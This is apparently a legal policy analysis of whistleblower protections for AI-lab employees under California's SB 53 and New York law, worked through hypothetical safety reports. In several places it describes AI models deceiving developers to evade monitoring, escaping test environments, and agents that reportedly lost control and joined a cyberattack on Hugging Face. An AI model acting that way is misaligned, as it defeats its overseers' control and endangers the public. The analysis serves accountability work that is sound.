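- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The Labor Code uses this list only to identify whose job qualifies. A covered employee can report a danger before any incident happens. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin 2025) objects that concerns should not have to end in such dramatic events before they merit whistleblowing, but the definition does not require that. Its stronger objection is that the definition leaves out employees whose work does not directly address these risks.

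The reference to property makes the group larger. The Business and Professions Code, which determines when a developer must report an incident to the state, counts unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. So if a hacker copied a model's weights and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. But an employee who guards the weights is arguably responsible, under the Labor Code, for addressing the risk of a critical safety incident, because a theft could cause a loss of property.

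On that reasoning, as LawAI points out, anyone with some responsibility for information security might be covered, which could be a substantial share of a developer's staff. A court could also read the definition to include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. That seems the better reading, since "addressing" a risk is a broad term and the legislature asked courts to construe the act liberally. Still, an employee whose status is unclear, such as a product manager who takes part in launch reviews, has to decide whether to report before any court has ruled on whether someone in her role is covered.

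### Breaches that any employee can report

Section 1102.5 still protects employees outside the covered group when they report a suspected violation of any law, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use it for violations of SB 53. A salesperson who reads the engineer's test results would therefore be protected for reporting that the company broke the act, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

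How much this is worth depends on what the act requires of the company.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
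| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Summarise catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when releasing a model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |

SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework changes the position of staff most. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill, and convened a working group on frontier AI. The group observed that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy and break no existing law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, quotes this observation, which describes report A almost exactly. Under SB 53, a large developer that departs from its framework breaks state law, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million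 per violation. Any employee with reasonable grounds can report the violation.

The duty concerns the framework that SB 53 requires, which may not be the document the public knows best. At Anthropic, it is the Frontier Compliance Framework, not the Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. An engineer might therefore report a breach of a promise that management had withdrawn the week before. She would still have a claim under the law if she reasonably believed the promise was in force.

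### Permitted recipients and forbidden contracts

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She may also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. She does not have to report internally first.

The act's list of who can receive a protected report omits California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency to which developers report critical safety incidents. An employee could report a breach of the law there under section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency, but would have to report elsewhere a danger that breaks no law. LawAI warns that "federal authority", which the act does not define, may not include members of Congress. If an employee reports to someone in human resources who has no authority over her,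 the company could argue that she told the wrong person, because that person might not be a covered employee.

SB 53 does not include journalists or independent safety organisations among the recipients of protected disclosures. It therefore does not protect disclosures of the kind OpenAI alleged when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, however serious the danger.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Because the ban covers enforcement, a developer cannot rely on such a contract even if the employee signed it before 2026. A separate provision bans new contracts that stop covered employees from making reports under section 1102.5.

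A 2024 complaint to the SEC alleged that OpenAI's old contracts required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If they did, OpenAI could not now use that term against a covered employee who makes a protected report. But a clause that only stopped an employee from criticising the company in a newspaper would not breach SB 53. The act does not mention former employees, so it is unclear how far the ban helps someone who signs an exit agreement and later wants to call the attorney general.

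Section 1107.1 lacks the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5, the general statute, so a covered employee who sends test logs to the attorney general has a stronger answer if the company says it dismissed her for revealing secrets. But section 1107.1 refers only to retaliation for disclosing information. Unlike section 1102.5, it does not cover people whom the employer merely suspects of reporting or who refuse to take part in a violation.

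### What a dismissed employee can get

A covered employee who is dismissed after reporting can sue. SB 53 gives her the same favourable rules of proof as section 1102.6, even if the danger she reported broke no law. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

A covered employee can also ask a court for an injunction, such as an order reinstating her while the case continues. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees as well as the harm to her. The company may still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to the claim.

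An appeal normally suspends the order being appealed, but an injunction under SB 53 stays in force during an appeal. This could matter a great deal at a company that releases a new model every few months. If an appeal kept an evaluation engineer off the job for a year, the company might release and replace the model she had warned about before she won.

The financial remedies are weaker. A successful plaintiff can recover attorney's fees, but, as LawAI notes, SB 53 left the Labor Code's $10,000 maximum penalty for retaliation unchanged. A large developer therefore faces a penalty of up to $1 million for violating its framework, but at most $10,000 for firing the person who reported the violation.

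A whistleblower's own lawsuit might deter the company more, but Luskin objects that the act provides no compensatory or punitive damages, and she expects expensive litigation over what relief is available. The text partly supports her objection, since section 1107.1 refers to lawsuits, fees and injunctions but not to damages. It also sets no deadline for suing. Its remedies add to those under other laws, which helps an employee who reported a violation and can also sue under section 1102.5. An employee who reported only a danger may have to persuade a court that section 1107.1 entitles her to damages, or that her dismissal was wrongful under general principles that California courts apply.

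### The three reports under SB 53

The engineer who wrote report A is almost certainly a covered employee, because she measures what models can do, including whether they would help someone make a biological weapon. If she works for a large frontier developer that promised the missing test in its SB 53 framework, she can report a violation to the attorney general or to her superiors. She should report a violation rather than a danger, because her logs show that nobody tested the model but not that it is dangerous.

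If the promise appears only in a voluntary document, her case is harder, but she could still argue that the company made a misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The company could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The report that the company published with the new model could also help her. A large developer has to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments there, so a summary that described the missing test as complete would be strong evidence of a violation.

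Report B has the same text but is not protected, because its author is self-employed and sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 protect only employees. The September committee analysis lists red-teamers and auditors as people the final bill does not protect. The author can still contact the attorney general, and if he is right, the company has broken the law. But SB 53 would not stop the developer from ending his contract, and its ban on restrictive contracts does not apply to him.

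The engineer who wrote report C has seen the model get out of its test environment, and she fears that it could attack a hospital on its own. Her concerns fit two of the categories, autonomous cyberattacks and evading control. But she admits that she cannot say how many people an attack would hurt, so her report as written does not show a catastrophic risk.

Suppose an employee works out that a model could disable the systems of a small hospital with 30 patients in intensive care. Even if all 30 died, the harm would be below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so section 1107.1 would not protect her for reporting the risk unless the attack also did more than $1 billion of damage. It would protect her if the vulnerable system controlled equipment for 400 patients across a network of hospitals and she had reasonable cause to believe that a single attack would kill or seriously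 injure more than 50 of them. She would not have to prove that figure, but her report should include her estimate and its basis to show that she had reasonable cause.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case of a similar danger. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. There is no report of deaths or of damage approaching $1 billion. An employee who had predicted that attack and nothing worse would not have been warning of a catastrophic risk, so she would have been protected only if she suspected a violation. To qualify without one, she would have had to fear that the same weakness could lead to something much larger, a reasonable fear but harder to document.

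### What the legislature took out

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected more people and covered more dangers than the final law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (16 July 2025) analyzes one of these drafts.

| | Draft of July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
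| Reportable danger | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any that the model conducts or assists | Those without meaningful human oversight |
| Outside evaluators | Contracts may not stop them from disclosing certain information to the authorities | No provision |

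The final law generally narrowed what employees can report, except that halving the casualty threshold made more dangers reportable. Under the July draft, an employee could have reported that a model would help criminals attack a power grid. Under the final law, she can report this cyberattack danger only if the model would act without meaningful human oversight or escape control. LawAI criticises this gap, which is strange in a law about catastrophic harm because the number of victims does not depend on whether a human ordered the attack.

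In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the removal of contractors among the changes. It gave no more specific reason for this, and noted that the whistleblower provisions were mainly another committee's responsibility. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. It connects the final wording with companies' wish to avoid bad publicity and protect their trade secrets.

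The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still objected that the bill "unnecessarily re-writes" whistleblower law for a single industry. They said existing law already covered AI safety and deliberately tied protection to illegal acts so that everyone knew which reports were protected. Anthropic supported the bill and listed whistleblower protections among the things it would achieve. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

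Part of the business groups' case was wrong. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting people who report substantial dangers to public health or safety, but its whistleblower section concerns fraud and securities rules. They also cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, but by their own description it covers unsafe working conditions, which would not include an engineer's fear that a model will attack a hospital.

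### The dispute over its limits

The business groups had a better argument about vagueness. Researchers often disagree about how dangerous a new model is, so employers and employees may not know in advance whether a worry amounts to a "specific and substantial danger". LawAI is also concerned about uncertainty but draws the opposite conclusion, fearing that the threshold will discourage reporting because the harm from a new kind of technology is so hard to calculate. It points out that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

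A fixed number of victims gives employers the clear standard they wanted only after the harm has happened. Before a release, an engineer may be able to show that a model attacks real computer systems but have no way of knowing whether it would hurt 20 people or 200. With a lower threshold, or none, she would only have to judge whether the danger is serious, which she is better placed to do.

The single-incident rule can also exclude harm that builds up across incidents. LawAI gives the example of one model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times. Each incident might fall below the threshold, even though the total harm would be far above it. Chatbots can cause harm in this way. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that include ChatGPT coaching people to kill themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,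 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If those claims are true, an employee who had warned of the danger would probably have had no protection under section 1107.1, however many users died. Section 1102.5 might have protected them, because the states allege violations of law. The best defence of the narrow rule is that harms that build up case by case are more likely to involve a violation of ordinary law than a sudden catastrophe caused by a new kind of machine.

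No comparable defence exists for leaving out contractors. LawAI sees an advantage in limiting danger reports to covered employees because the people responsible for a risk are well placed to judge it and will make better-informed reports. That is a reason to exclude the salesperson, but a self-employed red-teamer may know more about a model's dangers than most employees do. San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. A developer that wanted fewer protected reporters could have contractors do more of its testing.

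Critics also object that the law never explicitly protects going public, even when the danger is imminent. The legislature found that employees' reports may contain information that could threaten public safety if it became known, and exempted the reports from California's public records law. That concern is reasonable for the results of a biological weapons test, which might help someone build a weapon, but less convincing for a warning without technical details. If her contract forbade it, an employee whose report the attorney general had ignored for six months could not safely tell a newspaper even that she had filed one.

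### Which companies it covers now

California publishes no list of frontier developers, and most companies do not disclose how much computing power they use. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI a large one. That count is out of date and was probably too low even then, because it left out developers that had crossed the computing power threshold without saying so.

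SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to have a framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written frameworks to comply with it, so both treat themselves as large. xAI is almost certainly large too, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates and xAI's owner, SpaceX, earns billions of dollars a year. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test and, judging by the scale of their models, have very probably passed the computing test.

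Whether an employee is protected depends on the law governing their employment as well as the developer's size. LawAI explains that the Labor Code governs only employment under Californian law. A Google DeepMind researcher with a British contract would therefore probably have to rely on British law, even if she worked on the same model as a colleague in Mountain View. The definitions of frontier and large frontier developers may also change, because the state's technology department has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them.

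### The first lawsuits

Nobody appears to have brought a public retaliation claim under section 1107.1 yet. The closest case is Devin Kim's suit of 9 June 2026 against xAI and SpaceX (Berg, 2026, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). Kim, a former leader at xAI, says his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. Section 1107.1 was not yet in force then. Kim's claims are for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law (Spokesman-Review, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*).

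Kim's complaint says he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. He had to connect the danger to illegality because the older law, section 1102.5, protects reports about violations. If a developer dismissed a covered employee today for a similar warning about weapons, she could rely on SB 53 without having to connect the danger to a violation.

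On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit was not brought by a whistleblower, and the complaint's caption cites unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

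Bonta has asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Section 1102.5 protects an OpenAI employee who responds if she has reason to think her information reveals a violation of law, even if she is not a covered employee under SB 53. A contractor who responded with the same information would take a greater risk.

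The suit could also help people with concerns like report C. LawAI had doubted that the attorney general had a clear mandate to act on a danger that broke no law. Bonta argues that reckless testing of dangerous models is itself illegal because it creates a public nuisance. If a court agrees, an engineer who sees a model repeatedly escape from its test environment could report a suspected nuisance under section 1102.5 without having to estimate the number of likely victims. Even before a ruling, she could cite the state's lawsuit as a reason to believe the company was breaking the law, but she would have to remove the statement in her report that she knows of no law it has broken.

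## California's SB 53: the anonymous channel, the notices and the state's handling of reports

SB 53 also requires every large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously (Labor Code section 1107.1(e)). The process covers the same violations and dangers that the act protects employees for reporting. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not have to provide one.

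According to the text reproduced by AGORA, the developer must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report.

The monthly update requires a channel that carries messages in both directions, as the hotlines at OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company cannot update an anonymous reporter through a suggestion box or a one-way web form. The rule on board reports is also fairly demanding. The company must share "the disclosures and responses", so a table listing the number of open and closed cases would probably not be enough.

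LawAI thinks all employees can most likely use the channel to report violations of law. This is a generous reading, since SB 53 mentions only covered employees. But a developer can open its channel to everyone, and many probably will, because running a second hotline for a small group would be more trouble.

### Report A over six months

Suppose a large developer releases a model on Monday 1 February 2027 without running the biological weapons test it promised in its SB 53 framework. The next day the engineer sends report A through the anonymous channel. She names the chief scientist, an officer of the company, as the person who approved the release.

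- 2 February: She uploads her logs. The act sets no deadline for acknowledging receipt, so she may hear nothing for a month.
- 2 March: The first update is due. The company writes that its compliance team has copied the logs and taken no other action.
- 31 March: The company sends her report and its response so far to every officer and director except the chief scientist.
- 2 April: In the second update, the company confirms that nobody ran the test.
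- 2 May: The company writes that the evaluation team is running the test now.
- 2 June: The company writes that the model gave little help with weapons, and that no model can now go out without a signed test record.
- 30 June: The officers and directors receive the next quarterly report.
- 2 July: The company tells her that it has closed the case.
- 2 August: She may hear nothing more, because the act does not specify whether updates continue after a case closes.

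The company has met its duties on the channel throughout, but the public used an untested model for four months. The act does not require a developer to finish an investigation by a set date or to withdraw a model while it investigates. A less cooperative company could have written "the investigation continues, and we have taken no action" every month and argued that this counted as an update.

The updates still help the engineer. By April she has the company's written confirmation that nobody ran the test, and she can take it to the attorney general without waiting for the case to close.

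The directors might also have heard later than they did in this example. The act requires sharing "at least once each quarter" but does not tie the timing to the date of a report. If the company had briefed its board in January, before the engineer reported, it could argue that its next briefing was not due until 30 June, almost five months after her report.

SB 53 does not require a company to share a report with an officer accused in it, but it does not forbid the company from doing so. The exception covers only accused officers, so the other officers, including the accused's closest colleagues, would still receive the report.

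### What counts as a reasonable process

The legislature did not define "reasonable", and no court appears to have interpreted the word in this section. The act does not specify who should investigate, whether the investigator must be independent of the people who approved the release, or whether the reporter can appeal. This flexibility has some advantages, since a procedure that suits a company with thousands of staff might not suit one with 200. But an engineer has to decide whether to trust the channel before a court has ruled on whether it is adequate.

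Enforcement is also uncertain. The act's civil penalty applies to breaches of its rules in the Business and Professions Code, but the duties to run a channel and give notices are in the Labor Code. A covered employee could ask a court to order the company to send her overdue updates, but it would be hard for her to sue without revealing her identity.

The state may also be able to enforce these duties through the Unfair Competition Law, which Attorney General Rob Bonta relies on in his suit against OpenAI. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, describes the law as a ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. A developer without a channel would be breaking the Labor Code, and Bonta could argue that this was an unlawful practice.

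NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI has not yet had to answer that allegation in court. If the state proved it, OpenAI would struggle to argue that its reporting channel was reasonable, because staff had been discouraged from using it.

### When anonymity fails

The channel is open to any covered employee who reports in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Suppose the engineer who wrote report C honestly thinks that the model could kill more than 50 people but has no estimate to support the number. She can use the channel, but anonymity may be her only protection, because she may have no claim under the act if someone identifies her and the company fires her.

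The act's text leaves some doubt about whether it forbids retaliation against people who are entitled to use the anonymous channel, though LawAI considers it clear that it does. The act lists the recipients of protected disclosures, and the channel is not among them. If an outside vendor or a compliance officer receives the messages, the company could argue that the reporter told someone who is not on the list. Nobody has tested this argument, but a court would probably reject it, since the legislature asked for a liberal reading and is very unlikely to have meant to let companies punish people for using a channel it required.

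The small number of covered employees also makes anonymous reporters easier to identify. If a company limits the channel to these employees, every report comes from someone on a short list. SB 53 does not forbid a company from trying to identify the reporter.

The company might also guess wrong about who wrote report C. A colleague fired by mistake has disclosed nothing, so he may have no claim under section 1107.1. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not protect family members, which matters in the Bay Area because both spouses often work in the AI industry.

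A developer could fix much of this itself by opening the channel to all staff and contractors, so that more people could have written any given report, and by prohibiting attempts to identify the person who did.

### The notices

Every frontier developer, large or not, must give its covered employees clear notice of their rights and responsibilities under section 1107.1. It can do so in either of two ways:

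- It can keep a notice on display in every workplace it maintains, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and make sure that those who work remotely receive one periodically.
- It can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that all of them receive and acknowledge it.

A developer may choose between posting a notice and giving one each year, and it owes the notice only to covered employees. Only large frontier developers must have an anonymous channel. Some summaries misstate these duties. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents the posting and the yearly notice as both required, and for all employees. It also describes the anonymous channel as a duty of "employers".

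A company that followed the guide would do more than the law requires. But an employee who relied on the guide might wrongly think her company had broken the law because she received no yearly form. A salesperson who received the notice might also wrongly believe that the act protects her if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 lets a developer either post a notice of rights in the workplace or send one every year. The lack of annual notices in OpenAI's 2026 policy is therefore not by itself evidence of a breach, because OpenAI may be posting the notice instead. Luskin welcomes both the secure channel and the workplace posting, though she describes posting as a requirement rather than one of two options.

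For the employee, the yearly notice is probably better than a poster. If the company sends it only to covered employees, her copy is evidence that the company considered her one, which could settle a dispute over the act's vague definition of who is covered. A developer that wants to notify only those employees almost has to decide who they are, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises companies' chief lawyers to identify them. The drawback is that the signed acknowledgements also give the company a list of the people who could have written an anonymous report.

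### Reports to the attorney general

An engineer who is dissatisfied with her company's updates can call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to LawAI, the law directs the attorney general to refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation.

For report A, that authority is the attorney general, who enforces the duty to comply with a published framework. Report C has no obvious recipient. LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

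Under SB 53, an engineer who reports to her company should hear back every month. The law does not require the attorney general to acknowledge a report, investigate it or tell the reporter what happened, so she may never hear back if she reports to the state instead.

A covered employee's report is exempt from California's Public Records Act, so neither a journalist nor the company can obtain it through a public-records request. The exemption does not mention reports from other employees. For example, a salesperson's report that the company had broken SB 53 would need another exemption to stay private.

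The attorney general may also pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. He must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 does not list the reporter's identity among these considerations or require him to remove her name, though he may well do so. Elsewhere, the law does require Cal OES to restrict access to companies' reports on their internal use of models. An engineer who wants to limit who learns her name may want to ask how it will be handled before giving it.

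Beginning on 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that he has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. The report could provide the first official count of how many people use these protections, but if only three people have reported, he may be able to reveal little more than that number without making one of them recognisable.

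### Companies' own incident reports

Developers send their 15-day reports of critical safety incidents to a different office, Cal OES, and their 24-hour reports of imminent danger to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The act makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule. It does not state whether an urgent disclosure to the police replaces the report to Cal OES, so a careful developer would make both.

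| | Covered employee's report to the attorney general | Developer's incident report to Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's rules for developers | A critical safety incident |
| Deadline | None | 15 days after discovery |
| What the office must do | Refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority | Review the report |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
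| Onward transmission | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yearly summary from 2027 | Attorney general | Cal OES |

Lawyers have confused the roles of the attorney general and Cal OES. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) says developers' incident reports go to the attorney general, so a company that relied on it could miss its deadline for reporting to Cal OES. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) wrongly describes Cal OES as responsible for a whistleblower system. The act instead requires Cal OES to set up a mechanism for developers and members of the public to report incidents. An employee can use it as a member of the public, but the act says only that Cal OES "may" review reports from the public.

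An internal report can trigger the company's deadline for reporting to the state. Suppose that on 2 February 2027 the engineer reports that a model has deceived the company to escape monitoring, in a way that meets the act's definition of a critical safety incident. If the company "discovers" the incident when it reads her message that day, it must tell Cal OES by 17 February, two weeks before its first update to her is due. The company might argue that it discovers an incident only after its investigators have confirmed the facts. The act does not define "discover", and Mondaq advises companies to decide on their own definition.

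An employee may not know whether her company has reported an incident. LawAI sees an advantage in this uncertainty, because a developer that wants to avoid unnecessary calls to the attorney general has a reason to tell its staff when it has reported an incident.

### What the two offices have built

When Mondaq published its advice, Cal OES had only contact details on its website. The office has since opened a secure portal where, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers and the public can submit incident reports confidentially. Developers can also use the portal to file their summaries of risks from using models internally. The page does not explain which reports by employees the law protects.

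The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of the incident rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is probably because most of the incident categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. An OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking the law by not reporting the attack would therefore have been wrong, though perhaps reasonably so.

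Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an inquiry in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The company admitted to his office that it had had more than 80 losses of control, which NPR reports is more than it had disclosed publicly. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI had reported any of them to Cal OES, because those reports are confidential. Bonta also said that OpenAI had failed to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

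OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. If the law included this duty, an engineer who saw her company run a dangerous evaluation unmonitored could report a violation without having to predict how many people it might hurt.

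*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape for years how California manages risks. It also argues that the state must do more to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. LawAI had urged both offices to gain specialist expertise, and one of the report's writers now works at Cal OES.

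The California Attorney General's Office appears to have no page designed for AI employees. Its announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), sent anyone with information about cybersecurity incidents to its general reporting page and did not mention the whistleblower hotline or the protections in SB 53. New York's attorney general has appealed more directly to people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* reports that she has asked them to file confidential complaints through a secure whistleblower portal.

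## New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom: laws that cover warnings of public danger

The engineer who wrote report C probably fails California's test because she cannot show that the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If she worked in New York, Chicago or London, she would not have to meet a casualty threshold. General employment law in all three places can protect people who warn of danger to the public, even if they don't know of any broken rule. These laws cover small and large companies across industries, so she could rely on them without showing how much computing power went into a model.

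### Section 740 in New York

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, is the state's general whistleblower law for private companies. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee for telling a supervisor or a public body about an activity, policy or practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also protects her if she objects to the practice, refuses to take part in it, or gives information to a public body investigating it. An engineer fired for refusing to help release a dangerous model could therefore have a claim in New York, whereas SB 53 protects only disclosures.

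The "or" in that test took effect on 26 January 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. The older version, quoted in Counsel Stack's *Starikov v. CEVA Freight, LLC*, required a violation of law that itself created the danger, so report C would have failed under it.

Report C would now probably qualify. Section 740 sets no minimum number of victims, though a court might not consider a danger to one person a danger to "the public". The harder question is whether the danger is "substantial and specific". In a ruling under the older text, reproduced by Leagle, a New York court held that an employer's continuous failure to check whether applicants could legally work did not meet that description. A model that breaks into hospital computers is much closer to the ordinary meaning of the words,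 but the engineer has only seen the model leave a test environment. Her case would be stronger if the model had also broken into a realistic copy of a hospital network, and weaker if the company had already decided not to release the model, because she fears what will happen after release.

She must also choose the recipient carefully. A "supervisor" is someone who directs her work, or a manager with authority to correct "the violation of the law, rule or regulation" she complains of. The second half fits report C badly, because she alleges no violation. If she told only a compliance officer or an outside hotline, the company could argue that she had not told a supervisor. She can avoid that argument by sending a copy to her own manager. Public bodies include Congress, state legislatures, courts, police and government agencies, but not newspapers.

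Before going to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. California has no such rule. New York waives it in five situations:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment
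- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the practice

The exception for imminent danger does not mention reasonable belief, so she might have to prove that the danger was imminent. That would be difficult before the company had set a release date. The last exception suits her better if her manager has read the test results and approved the release anyway. Otherwise the safest course is to tell the manager in writing and wait, although section 740 does not define how long a "reasonable opportunity" is. A company that releases models every few months might release this one before she has waited long enough.

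Report B is much better protected in New York than in California. Section 740 counts individual independent contractors as employees if they work to further the employer's business and are not themselves employers. It therefore covers the self-employed red-teamer, and the developer may not end his contract because of his report. But he could lose this protection if he had an employee. If he worked through a company he had set up, the developer could argue that it had hired the company and not him.

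He also needs reasonable grounds to think that skipping the biological weapons test was illegal or dangerous. As in California, a violation would be easier to show than a danger, and New York's new AI law should help him show the violation.

### The RAISE Act's missing whistleblower section

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the act requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If that framework promised the missing test, the red-teamer could report a violation of state law and rely on section 740.

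The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower protections of its own. It lists ten sections, on subjects such as transparency, reporting and rulemaking, and none is about employees. An earlier version barred retaliation against employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

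Accounts differ on when legislators removed that section. Cooley, a law firm, attributes the removal to the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, says an earlier amendment to the bill removed it. MultiState is probably right, because it distinguishes this cut from the changes the governor negotiated and reports the sponsor's reason for it. The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said his office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct.

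He was largely right about retaliation. Section 740 covers contractors and dangers that aren't illegal, which is more than SB 53 does for most staff. But it doesn't require developers to run an anonymous channel or update the people who use it, and it doesn't ban contracts that prevent reports, as SB 53 does. A New York engineer is therefore well protected once she reports, but she may have no safe way to report inside the company unless her employer chooses to provide one.

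The governor's amendments also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which the original act defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under that ban, someone with a stronger version of report C could have alleged a violation. She now has to rely on the part of section 740 that covers danger.

### The attorney general's alert

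On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers who knew of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can do so confidentially or anonymously through her office's whistleblower portal. The alert applied to any worker with inside knowledge and did not name a company or an investigation, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

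James's office can already enforce the SHIELD Act, New York's data security law, and bring civil claims over hacking under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, without waiting for the RAISE Act. The federal law could matter for report C. If a model had broken into another company's systems during testing, an engineer might reasonably suspect a violation of hacking law, although it is unsettled how a law about people who gain unauthorised access applies to a model that does so unprompted.

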